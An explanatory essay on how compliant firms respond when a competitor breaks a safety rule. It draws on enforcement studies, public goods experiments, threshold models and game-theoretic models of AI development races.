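# How Compliant Firms Respond When One Firm Breaks Safety Rules

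## What counts as defection, and what can the other firms do?

A *defector* is a firm that openly breaks, or declines to join, a safety rule that most of its competitors follow. In December 2016, for example, Uber launched a self-driving pilot in San Francisco without a state testing permit. At least 23 other companies held that permit by the following March, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). The *compliant majority* are the competitors that were following the rule when news of the defection came out. They might copy the defector, keep following the rule, or try to get the defector punished, and there are reasonable arguments for expecting each response.

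### Who can punish a breach

The other firms' options depend largely on what kind of rule the defector broke, and the most useful way to sort rules is by who can punish a breach.

If the rule is a law or a licence condition, the state can enforce it. California's Vehicle Code, for example, allows tests of autonomous vehicles on public streets only with a permit, insurance and extensive data reporting, according to a legal note on JD Supra. Penalties for breaking such laws can be heavy. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, selected eight American pollution cases from 2000. In one, the vice-president of a Denver electroplating firm received a 12-month sentence after 56 warnings over ten years. In another, a steel company settled for a $9 million civil penalty and $85 million of new pollution controls.

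A regulator's guidance isn't legally binding, though it can read much like a law. The US Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) commits the Fed not to bring an enforcement action based only on a "violation" of guidance. Its examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice and criticise practices that endanger a bank. One advocacy group objected that the rule would signal to banks that they had more room to ignore guidance. If that is right, a bank that copies a rival's disregard for guidance runs a fairly small legal risk.

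Firms write an industry code, usually through a trade association, which is then responsible for punishing violations. The association can warn a member, publish a finding against it or expel it, but it may not use these powers.

A voluntary pledge usually has no designated enforcer. Arnaldi (2017), in *Changing Me Softly*, a study of nanotechnology, describes "soft" rules in general as explicit but voluntary or non-binding, with no clearly defined authority to monitor or enforce them. Such rules still have some force, although many critics consider them "toothless", as the law professor Aram Gavoor put it in the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Reflections from the 2025 Soft Law Summit*. A firm that breaks a pledge can lose customers and goodwill, and Thornton and colleagues use the term "social license" for the public expectations that activists, journalists and local politicians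 enforce in this way. A government may also threaten to pass a law. For example, European carmakers agreed with the European Commission to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars under the threat of legislation.

Much of the evidence on how firms react to a rival's breach comes from finance, where rules protect depositors, customers and the stability of markets rather than physical safety. The comparison still seems fair for most purposes. A bank that skips a costly check, like a car company that skips a test, saves money at once and puts competitive pressure on its rivals, while much of the eventual damage falls on outsiders or on the industry's reputation. The comparison is weakest on public reaction. A road death is far more likely to make the news than a mis-sold account, so evidence from finance probably understates how quickly the public can turn on a defector.

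### Four ways to defect

In an open breach, the firm breaks the rule without hiding it. Competitors can then see for themselves whether the breach goes unaddressed, and for how long.

A concealed breach counts as a defection here only when somebody exposes it. In one of the eight pollution cases, the manager of a wastewater plant in Rodeo, California, admitted to letting wastewater bypass treatment and tampering with the monitoring on 473 days between 1995 and 1997. The government's press release about him also reported his prison sentence. News of a concealed breach often includes the punishment, which is a reason to expect rivals to react to it differently than to an open breach.

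Sometimes the firm disputes how the rule is interpreted and says it is complying. The steel company in the $9 million settlement said it had broken no environmental law. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous vehicles under California's definition because they needed a human monitor. Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) reported that Uber also kept the cars on the road after the state ordered it to stop. Unlike a plain breach, a disputed reading lets competitors lawfully do the same thing if it prevails.

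Finally, a firm can refuse to sign, which is possible only with codes and pledges. The signatories then have no breach to punish, but they still face a competitor with lower costs.

### What a compliant firm can do

A compliant firm that hears of the defection has roughly six options and can combine some of them. For instance, it can keep its own standards while lobbying for looser ones.

- Match the defector, which means lowering its own compliance *because* the competitor has lowered theirs. A firm that was going to cut corners anyway is not matching.
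- Hold its line. To an outsider this looks the same as not having noticed.
- Advertise the difference. This works only if customers care about safety and can tell who is safer, and it may remind them that the product is dangerous.
- Report the defector, or lobby. The firm might lobby for enforcement or a stricter rule, but also for permission to do what the defector is doing.
- Join with others to sanction the defector, by expelling it from the association or refusing to deal with it.
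- Leave the market, or the part of it where the defector has the advantage.

Firms that impose joint sanctions lose time and business, and each would rather leave the job to the others. They may still impose them, since Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people in the laboratory punish free riders heavily even when punishing is costly and brings them no material benefit.

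### Why should one defection change anything?

The standard starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms can each keep a rule or break it. Each firm earns *R* if both keep it and *P* if both break it. If only one breaks it, that firm earns *T* (for temptation) and the other earns *S* (for sucker). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the ordering *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. A firm therefore earns more by breaking the rule whatever the other firm does, since *T* is more than *R* if the other keeps it and *P* is more than *S* if the other breaks it. So two self-interested firms both break the rule and earn *P*, when both could have earned *R* by keeping it.

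If each firm can also stay out of the market, for a payoff between *P* and *R*, breaking the rule is no longer always the best move, because staying out is better when the other firm breaks it. A rational firm therefore enters only if it expects the other to keep the rule.

With more than two firms, the usual model is a public good, which every member of a group enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. Examples are an industry's good name and the absence of a disaster that would bring harsh new regulation on every firm. Firms provide these goods mostly by refraining from harmful acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote in 1916 that if everyone but one person refrains from some harmful act, the community loses very little, and the one who goes ahead gains far more than his share of that loss.

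Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a version with simple numbers. Four players get 20 tokens each and can keep them or put them into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player earns

20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions).

If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If nobody contributes, each has 20. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the free rider gets 44 and the others get 24.

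If one of those three players also quit, that player would go from 24 to 36, a gain of 12. Quitting would have brought the same gain before anyone had defected (from 32 to 44). The first defection has therefore made the player poorer but has not increased the selfish incentive to quit. In public goods games of this type, the incentive to defect does not depend on how many others cooperate. The encyclopedia also reports an argument by Brennan and Brooks that in more realistic cases, where each extra contribution adds less than the one before, the incentive to defect rises with the number of cooperators. If so, one firm's defection should make the others slightly more inclined to keep cooperating.

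On the simplest account, a purely selfish firm would have broken the rule already, so it is unclear why any firm would follow a defector. Something must connect one firm's breach to another firm's choice. The defector may take customers from the firms that still pay for compliance. Those firms may learn how serious the regulator is from what happens to the defector. Or the people who run them may care about fairness.

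The fairness explanation has considerable laboratory support. A *conditional cooperator* contributes to a common good if enough others do, and stops if they do not. Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students in Zurich to state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. The students played only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Half of them (22) gave more as the others' average rose. Thirteen gave nothing whatever the others did, and six raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them. The conditional cooperators mostly gave somewhat less than the average they were responding to, so the researchers infer that contributions would keep falling if such a group played repeatedly.

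Companies with shareholders and lawyers are very different from students with tokens in an experiment. But people make the decisions in companies too, and people who dislike being the "sucker" others free-ride on can be reluctant to contribute even when contributing would benefit them.

### Erosion and reinforcement

There are two main hypotheses about the outcome. *Erosion* means the defection lowers compliance among the other firms, because they are losing business, have learned that nobody enforces the rule, or resent paying for a good that the defector enjoys for free. *Reinforcement* means the defection raises their compliance. A regulator may punish the defector and make the others more cautious, lawmakers may write a stricter rule, or the public may blame the whole industry, leaving every member with a *collective reputation* to repair.

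Both hypotheses can be true of the same firms. Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of people would comply with any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would go along as long as the 5 percent were caught and punished. These figures are only an administrator's rule of thumb, but if Bowles was roughly right, compliance in the large middle group will erode unless somebody acts against the defector, and will be reinforced if the defector is caught and punished.

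Thornton and colleagues looked for this middle group in a telephone survey of 233 facilities in the same industries as their eight pollution cases. They were studying *enforcement spillovers*, which are changes in the behaviour of unpunished firms caused by the punishment of another firm. Of those who answered, 63 percent said that hearing of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to do something. Most had reviewed their existing programmes, but 32 percent had installed new equipment. The details mostly suggest that fear was not the cause. Only 42 percent recognised the case from their own industry, and firms that knew of more penalties did not, in general, think detection or punishment more likely. Thornton and colleagues estimate that between 10 and 20 percent had responded to the particular case they were asked about. On their reading, a penalty mainly reminds firms to check their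 own routines and reassures them that compliance is not foolish, because competitors who cheat do not keep the advantage.

Many firms comply out of duty, habit or concern for their reputation, and the survey also suggests that they may keep complying after a competitor breaks the rules.

### What would show that a firm responded?

A firm matches a defection if it starts breaking the rule after the defection becomes public and would not have done so otherwise. It reinforces the rule if it instead tightens its compliance when it otherwise would not have. Researchers can sometimes look up whether a firm changed its behavior after the news, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the defection. A good study therefore needs a believable substitute, such as the behavior of similar firms that did not compete with the defector or had not heard the news.

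Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, lists three sources of evidence on whether people influence one another: controlled experiments, what people say about their own reasons, and records of what they did. Experiments isolate causes best, but few involve real firms. Statements warrant some suspicion because a company that has cut corners has a motive to blame a competitor. Records cover the most firms but are easy to misread in two ways.

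One trap is a common cause that acts on all the firms at once. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the problem to watching a person and a mirror image move together: without some knowledge of optics, no number of observations would reveal which one was moving the other, or whether something else was moving both. A simplified version of his model shows how bad this can get. Let a firm's rate of violations be

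*y* = *βm* + *γz*,

where *m* is the average rate in the industry, *z* is some outside pressure such as falling profits, and *β* measures how far firms copy each other. If every firm is under the same pressure, they all behave alike, *m* equals *y*, and the equation becomes *y* = *γz*/(1 − *β*). Now suppose that violations turn out to be exactly 2*z*. Perhaps firms do not copy at all and react strongly to pressure (*β* = 0, *γ* = 2). Perhaps they copy a lot and react half as strongly (*β* = 0.5, *γ* = 1). The data fit both equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help. Manski adds that researchers who do not already know whom people compare themselves with cannot work it out from behaviour alone. A study of banks, for example, has to decide on other grounds whether a bank watches its neighbours or the largest national lenders.

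The other mistake is to assume that violations discovered after a scandal also began after it. When a scandal breaks at one company, regulators and journalists start looking at its competitors and often find the same violations there. The list of offenders grows month by month, which looks very much like contagion even if the competitors' violations began years before the scandal. To tell the difference, we need to know when each firm began to break the rule, which is usually much harder to establish than when somebody found out. Similarly, a company that announces stricter controls the week after a rival's disgrace may have ordered them the year before.

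## When does it pay a compliant firm to follow the defector?

A firm that breaks a safety rule can take customers from compliant firms and reveal how serious the regulator is. Its breach can also make firms doubt that others will keep the rule, or give it a better chance of winning a prize that only one firm can have. Economists and sociologists have modeled these cases differently, and their models give different predictions about what happens after a single defection. All the figures below are illustrative.

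### Weighing a fine against lost business

Consider a firm that decides once, for the coming year. If it stops complying, it saves the cost of compliance and wins back whatever business the defector has taken. But it risks a fine and loses some of its reputation. It matches the defector if

compliance cost saved + business recovered > (chance of a fine × size of the fine) + reputation lost.

Suppose a firm spends $2 million on compliance. If it matched the defector, it would save that money and recover $0.5 million in business, but it would lose $1 million through damage to its reputation and risk a $20 million fine. If the firm believes it has a 10 percent chance of being fined, matching gains it $2.5 million at an expected cost of $3 million, so it complies. If the regulator then leaves the defector alone and the firm lowers its estimate to 5 percent, the expected cost falls to $2 million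 and the firm matches. If the regulator instead fines the defector and the estimate goes up to 20 percent, the expected cost rises to $5 million, twice the gain, and the firm complies.

The same breach can therefore either erode or reinforce compliance, depending on what the regulator does next. Breaking the rules now pays if the chance of a fine is below 7.5 percent. Before the defection, the threshold was 5 percent, because the firm had no lost business to recover. Losing customers gave the firm more reason to break the rules, but it would still have complied as long as it believed the chance of a fine was 10 percent.

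How much a firm should learn from one case depends on why it puts the chance of a fine at 10 percent. A firm that thinks the regulator fines one offender in ten at random learns nothing from a single case. But a firm may instead think there is a one-in-ten chance that the regulator is serious, and that a serious regulator would fine every offender. That firm can tell from a single case whether the regulator is serious.

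Most firms are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that the regulator is strict and fines 18 percent of offenders, or lax and fines 2 percent. By Bayes' rule, one unpunished breach lowers its estimate of the chance of a fine only from 10 to 9.3 percent, because even the strict regulator lets most offenders go. A single fine would instead raise the estimate to 16.4 percent, because the lax regulator rarely fines anyone. The estimate would fall below 7.5 percent only after four unpunished breaches in a row.

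So when fines are rare, firms should learn more from a fine than from the absence of one. A fall from 10 to 5 percent after a single case makes sense mainly when the breach is open and the regulator plainly knows about it but does nothing. Judging by Thornton and colleagues' survey, real firms may also update less than the arithmetic suggests.

### Can nine firms carry on without the tenth?

The one-year sum leaves out what the other firms will do next year. A firm may keep complying because its own breach would end everyone else's compliance. A *trigger strategy* is a plan to cooperate until someone defects and then stop.

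In a model industry of ten identical firms, each firm can pay *c* each year to comply, which gives every firm, itself included, a benefit *b*. Since *b* is smaller than *c*, no firm would comply for its own direct benefit. If *m* firms comply, each of them earns *mb* − *c* that year. If one of them quits, it earns (*m* − 1)*b* that year from the others' compliance and nothing afterwards, because the others stop too.

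Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar of next year's profit. Earning *mb* − *c* every year is then worth (*mb* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) today. Complying is at least as good as quitting if

(*mb* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ (*m* − 1)*b*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and collecting terms gives

*δ* ≥ (*c* − *b*)/((*m* − 1)*b*).

The top of the fraction is what a firm saves in the year it quits. The bottom is the yearly benefit it gets from the other compliers, which it stands to lose. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.3:

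| Compliers | Each complier earns | A firm that quits earns, for one year | Lowest discount factor that sustains compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | none |

One defection barely changes how much firms must value future profit to keep complying. The other nine can continue as long as each values next year's dollar at 29 cents or more, and a healthy company would normally value it at far more. Each of the nine has lost 0.3 a year and cannot get it back by quitting. A firm that cares only about profit compares its 1.7 with the zero it would earn if compliance collapsed, not with the defector's 2.7.

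The nine will keep complying only if they treat the tenth as an exception. If all ten had planned to stop as soon as anyone defected, compliance would end, and that threat may be what had kept the tenth firm compliant. Forgiving a defector also encourages others to defect, because every firm would rather earn 2.7 outside the group than 1.7 inside it. If the firms forgave each new defector, the group could shrink to four. It would stop there if the four were patient enough, because three compliers would each lose money, so each of the four knows that leaving would end the arrangement. Which outcome occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other, which the algebra doesn't determine.

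Stopping compliance is also a poor way to punish the defector. If one of the nine compliant firms stops complying in retaliation, the defector loses 0.3 a year, but so does each of the other eight. If all nine stop, the defector loses 2.7 and the nine lose a combined 15.3. A fine or an expulsion falls mainly on the offender, so compliant firms have a reason to report the defector rather than copy it.

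The formula assumes everybody notices a breach within the year. If discovery takes *k* years, the defector gets *k* years of free riding, and *δ* to the power *k* must reach the same fraction. For nine firms, a two-year delay raises the lowest workable discount factor from 0.29 to 0.54, and a four-year delay to 0.73. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found a similar effect in a model of two AI developers whose newest systems stay hidden until release. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

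### One threshold can decide the outcome

Identical firms tend to all comply or all defect. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies groups whose members differ. Here, a firm's *threshold* is the number of defectors at which it would defect too.

Mark Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot whatever the others do, one has a threshold of 1, one has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually everybody riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow.

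A firm's threshold is the number of other firms that must defect before it does too. If ten firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the firm with threshold 0 defects first, then the firm with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have defected. If the second firm's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first firm defects, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If instead the sixth firm's threshold is 6 rather than 5, defection stops after five firms. In general, the number of defectors in the next period equals the number of firms whose thresholds are at or below the current number of defectors, and the process ends when that number stops changing.

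Thresholds can come from beliefs about enforcement. Granovetter pointed out that the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows. Similarly, when a regulator has a small staff, each firm's risk of a fine falls as more firms break the rule. Suppose the chance of a fine is 30 percent divided by the number of firms in breach. The firm in the one-year example breaks even at 7.5 percent, so it will join once four others are in breach, because its chance of a fine would then be 6 percent. A firm that pays 3 for compliance rather than 2 breaks even at 12.5 percent and will join after only two others. On this view, one unpunished defector matters mostly because it helps draw in the firms with the highest compliance costs, whose breaches then lower the risk for the rest.

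Inferring a firm's character from the result is risky. Granovetter observed that newspapers would describe one crowd as radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, though the two crowds are almost identical. An industry in which nobody followed the defector may also be fragile. In the example with a single defector, a second firm might break the rule for an unrelated reason, such as being close to bankruptcy. With two defectors, both firms with a threshold of 2 would follow, and then all the others.

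In the simple version of the model, a firm that starts breaking the rules never stops, so compliance can only fall or stay where it is. Anything that reinforces compliance has to come from outside the model and raise firms' thresholds. A small increase might be enough. If a fine raised every threshold except the defector's by one, the collapsing industry would have only its original defector. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and it is always possible to find a set that fits what happened, so the model is better at explaining why similar industries end up differently than at forecasting what any one of them will do.

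### A race for one large prize

Some firms compete for a prize that goes mainly to whoever finishes first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race to dominate some field with AI, though the mathematics would fit a patent race equally well.

Two firms must complete a fixed number of development steps. A safe firm pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*. The firms divide a small income each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they tie. A firm that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. In each unsafe round, a firm may also be caught and lose that round's income.

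Each player in the model is always safe, always unsafe, or *conditionally safe*, which means it plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. In a simulated population of 100, players tend to imitate whichever strategy has been earning more.

Consider a short race, in which the prize dwarfs the income along the way. Take as the unit the whole prize divided by the number of rounds a safe firm needs. Two safe firms then earn ½ each per round. Two unsafe firms earn (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each, since they finish sooner but may lose everything. An unsafe firm facing a safe one earns (1 − *p*)*s*, and the safe firm gets nothing. Both firms do better if both are safe when ½ is more than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, or

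*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe play spreads through the population under a stricter condition. It has to do better than unsafe play on average, against a rival that is equally likely to be either. Adding up the payoffs against each kind of rival gives ½ + 0 for a safe firm and (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2) for an unsafe one, so safe play spreads when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a firm one and a half times as fast, the two risk boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, firms earn more if they all take the risk. Between the boundaries, they would all be better off playing safe, but unsafe play takes over. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that safe play spreads on its own. With five firms, the upper boundary rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe firm, which then wins.

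"Better off" here refers only to the firms, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the players' average payoff. They also tried a version in which a disaster reduces the safe rival's earnings, and the boundaries for the short race did not change. But neither version includes losses to anyone outside the race, so the region where the model favours risk-taking is surely too large for a technology that can hurt bystanders.

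The same payoffs can tell us what a single defection does. Suppose a firm believes its rival will play safe with probability *x*. Safe play then earns *x*/2 on average, unsafe play earns (1 − *p*)*s*(1 + *x*)/2, and safe play is better when

*p* > 1 − *x*/(*s*(1 + *x*)).

With *s* = 1.5, a firm that is 90 percent confident that its rival will stay safe stays safe itself at any risk above 0.68. If news of a breach cuts its confidence to 10 percent, it stays safe only at risks above 0.94. At risks between those figures, the defection causes the firm to cut corners too. At a risk of 0.5, the firm would have cut corners even against a rival it trusted completely, so the defector isn't to blame.

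Whether a compliant firm gains by following the defector depends a good deal on whether an accident leaves the market to the careful competitor or closes it to everyone. These payoffs assume that the safe firm gets nothing even when its unsafe rival has a disaster. Suppose instead that a surviving firm collects the prize if the other one crashes, and that the two firms' crashes are independent. At *p* = 0.6, staying safe against an unsafe rival then earns 0.6, while matching it earns 0.48. Staying safe would be the better reply at any risk above about 0.54.

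### Copying works only in a long race

The comparison with a distrusted rival assumes that the firm hears about the defection before the race begins. A conditionally safe firm finds out after one round, which is too late in a short race. With *s* = 1.5, the unsafe firm is half a step ahead by then. Both firms move at the same speed afterwards, so the unsafe firm keeps its lead and takes the whole prize. Copying the unsafe firm recovers some of the income along the way, but in a short race that income is worth almost nothing.

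The boundary for conditionally safe players is therefore also 1 − 1/(3*s*). *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that adding these players to the population does not make safe outcomes more common. Theorists usually expect the opposite, because copying the other player's last move is a well-known way to sustain cooperation in repeated dilemmas without a finishing line.

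Detection has little effect in a short race either, since it costs the unsafe firm only one round's income and doesn't affect the prize. Han and colleagues got the same result when detection also took away the income from later rounds. Similarly, a fine that would deter a firm with 2.5 to gain, as in the one-year sum, would be trivial to a firm that expects to win a whole market.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and a compliant firm can benefit from copying the defector. Han and colleagues mostly used a total income of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1. If nobody detects unsafe play, their formulas imply that always-safe players can compete with unsafe ones only when the risk is above 0.64. For conditionally safe players the threshold is 0.25, because an unsafe rival can exploit them for only one round.

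The 0.25 figure is probably too low. A conditionally safe firm facing an unsafe one plays unsafe from the second round on, but its payoffs don't account for the risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the figure would be 0.5, still an improvement on 0.64.

A high chance of detection reverses the ranking. If a firm has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each unsafe round, always-safe players do better than unsafe ones at any level of risk, while conditionally safe players do so only when the risk is above 0.17. A safe firm collects the whole round's income whenever its rival is caught, but a firm that copies its rival may also be caught. Matching a rival's unsafe behavior is therefore most useful as a deterrent where no regulator is watching.

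### Slowing the defector down instead

A firm can also retaliate without breaking the rule itself. Han and colleagues (2020) added a player that always acts safely. If a rival was unsafe in the previous round, this player slows the rival down, but also slows itself down in doing so. In practice, this could mean reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or refusing to work with it.

Punishing the defector can succeed where copying it fails, because punishment slows the defector and speed decides a short race. If the punisher can bring both firms to a halt, safe play wins out wherever it is collectively better. Punishment can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. However, punishment that slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe play at low risks, where the firms would all earn more by taking the chance. The researchers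 call this over-regulation, again counting only the firms' payoffs.

Their answer was to punish only firms that have promised to be safe. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, two firms can agree in advance to play safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. There are five strategies:

- sign and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others;
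- refuse to sign, but play safe anyway;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign and play unsafe openly;
- sign, keep the promise and punish a partner that cheats, but play unsafe if the other firm will not sign.

When the risk is low, firms that openly refuse to sign come to dominate. Punishers dominate at intermediate risks, and at high risks most firms act safely without signing anything. If punishing lowers the punisher's payoff nearly as much as the offender's, some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises the advantage over blanket sanctions, which is that unsafe play falls where safety is beneficial without being suppressed elsewhere.

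In the model, nobody punishes a firm that refuses to sign, but the punishers respond by playing unsafe themselves, so refusing brings no head start. The agreement therefore holds partly because its members would match an outsider's unsafe play. If real signatories stayed safe whatever outsiders did, other firms would have a better reason to stay out.

### Firms that look ahead

Two models from 2026 replace imitation with firms that calculate their own best response, and they reach rather different conclusions about pledges.

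In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two AI developers choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, both firms slow to the pace of safety research. Racing at full speed forever is then no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never did.

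In the middle range either outcome is possible, and the response to a defection depends on the firms' strategies. If they follow a trigger strategy, any departure from the safe pace starts a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the risk is not too high, this threat can sustain restraint if and only if both firms always prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In another equilibrium, a firm that has moved slightly too far ahead waits while the other speeds up to close the gap, and then both resume the safe pace. An observer could easily mistake this temporary correction for the start of a race.

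Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. With three competing laboratories, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, figures Gan took from another group's scenario. Under a common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. A voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

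The two papers differ about pledges largely because the laboratories in Gan's model choose one research effort for the whole period, so they can't use trigger strategies, which require them to watch each other and retaliate. This assumption seems too strict for companies that release products every few months, but it may be about right for decisions such as building a data centre, which a competitor can't respond to quickly.

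Gan also worked out how rivals react when one laboratory slows down slightly from the racing pace, and the same condition should apply in reverse when one speeds up. With *N* laboratories, the others move in the same direction if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. With two laboratories this is always true. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the others respond to a slightly faster rival by slowing down, because falling behind makes racing less worthwhile. Matching is therefore most likely between two close competitors, or where losing means losing nearly everything.

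### Imitation, unequal firms and new laws

Imitation, as the original race model describes it, seems a strange account of how a handful of companies would react to one breach. Players in that model compare earnings over many races and gradually adopt the strategies that earned more. A real race for a market may happen only once, and nobody knows who has won until it is over. It is more plausible that firms would copy a rival's last move, and there is some direct evidence for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. Still, the main dilemma does not depend on imitation, because unsafe racing also appears in models where firms calculate their best move.

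The assumption of a single large prize is harder to defend. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models of AI development mostly concentrate on winner-takes-all races. Where several firms can stay in business, the race starts to resemble its long version or the public-goods game, in which compliant firms can tolerate one defector much more easily.

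Except in the threshold model, the analysis above treats firms as identical. In practice, a market leader may gain so much from the industry's reputation that compliance pays for itself. If complying cost it 1 and brought it 1.2, it would comply whatever other firms did. The defector's identity also matters, because a small, marginal firm takes little business from the others. In the one-year calculation, a firm with no business to recover breaks the rule only if the chance of a fine is below 5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for a firm that has business to recover.

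None of the models includes a legislature, and adding one can make matching the defector more or less attractive. Suppose that each further breach makes a harsh new law 15 percentage points more likely, and that the law would cost the firm 4. This adds 0.6 to the expected cost of matching. The firm that believed in a 5 percent chance of a fine now compares 2.5 with an expected cost of 2.6, so it complies instead of matching.

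Suppose instead that lawmakers would respond to a collapse with a mild law that only made the old voluntary rule compulsory for all ten firms in the public-goods example. Each firm would then earn 2, more than the 1.7 that each of the nine earns while the tenth free-rides, so the threat of collapse would no longer keep the nine complying. But instead of breaking the rule to bring about the law, they could keep complying and lobby for it.

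## How do people in experiments react to one free rider?

The firms in most of these models care only about profit. People often care about other things too, and they can react to a free rider even when it costs them money. Economists usually study this with public goods experiments like the one in Zurich, where each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A contributor lost 0.6 tokens on each one contributed, while the group got back 1.6.

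### How many people follow a free rider?

Half of the Zurich students were conditional cooperators, and just under a third were free riders. Fischbacher and colleagues had the students fill in a table with the amount they would contribute for each average the others might give. One randomly chosen student's table in each group counted for real money, so a careless answer could be expensive. Four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly, and only 12 percent of the entries in the cooperators' tables were above that average.

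This habit of giving slightly less than the others is enough to bring contributions down even without a free rider. Suppose four conditional cooperators each give 10 tokens in round one, and in every later round each gives 90 percent of what the other three averaged in the round before. They give 9 tokens in round two and 6.6 in round five. If a free rider replaces one of them, the remaining three each see an average of 6.7 in round one, so they give 6 in round two and 1.3 in round five. In a group of ten with one free rider, the cooperators would still give 4.1 in round five, because one zero lowers an average of nine contributions less than an average of three.

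Later studies have found a fairly similar mix of types. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and that free riding was frequent. Very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about the same share of conditional cooperators as Fischbacher and colleagues, but a different mix of the other types. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) sorted people differently and put 38.8 percent in a group that matched others' contributions almost one for one.

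Fairness may not explain all of this. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* cites two experiments in which people played against computers. Nobody else gained from their contributions, yet the researchers could still sort them into contribution types. The study's management summary attributes at least 40 percent of conditional cooperation to causes such as confusion and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number sway a decision). A firm with accountants should make fewer such mistakes, so the laboratory shares are probably too high for firms.

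### One bad apple

A contribution table records what people plan to do, which may differ from what they do after several rounds with a free rider. In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) therefore sorted people into types before deliberately mixing them in groups. Groups with more selfish members did worse because the selfish players contributed less and led the conditional cooperators to contribute less too. The effect on conditional cooperators grew with the number of selfish players.

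A 2009 draft of the study describes the method. Volunteers filled in contribution tables online. On a later day the researchers brought in 49 people who had always given nothing or next to nothing, and 53 who had given more when others gave more. These 102 people played in groups of three, with 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.5. The groups covered every possible mix and stayed together for 15 rounds. Just under half the players learned how many of each type were in their group. Before that, everyone had played a single opening round in a different group with the same mix. The average contributions were:

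| Group | Told the mix: opening round | Told the mix: next round | Not told: opening round | Not told: next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three selfish | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Two selfish, one cooperator | 3.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| One selfish, two cooperators | 10.1 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Three cooperators | 13.8 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

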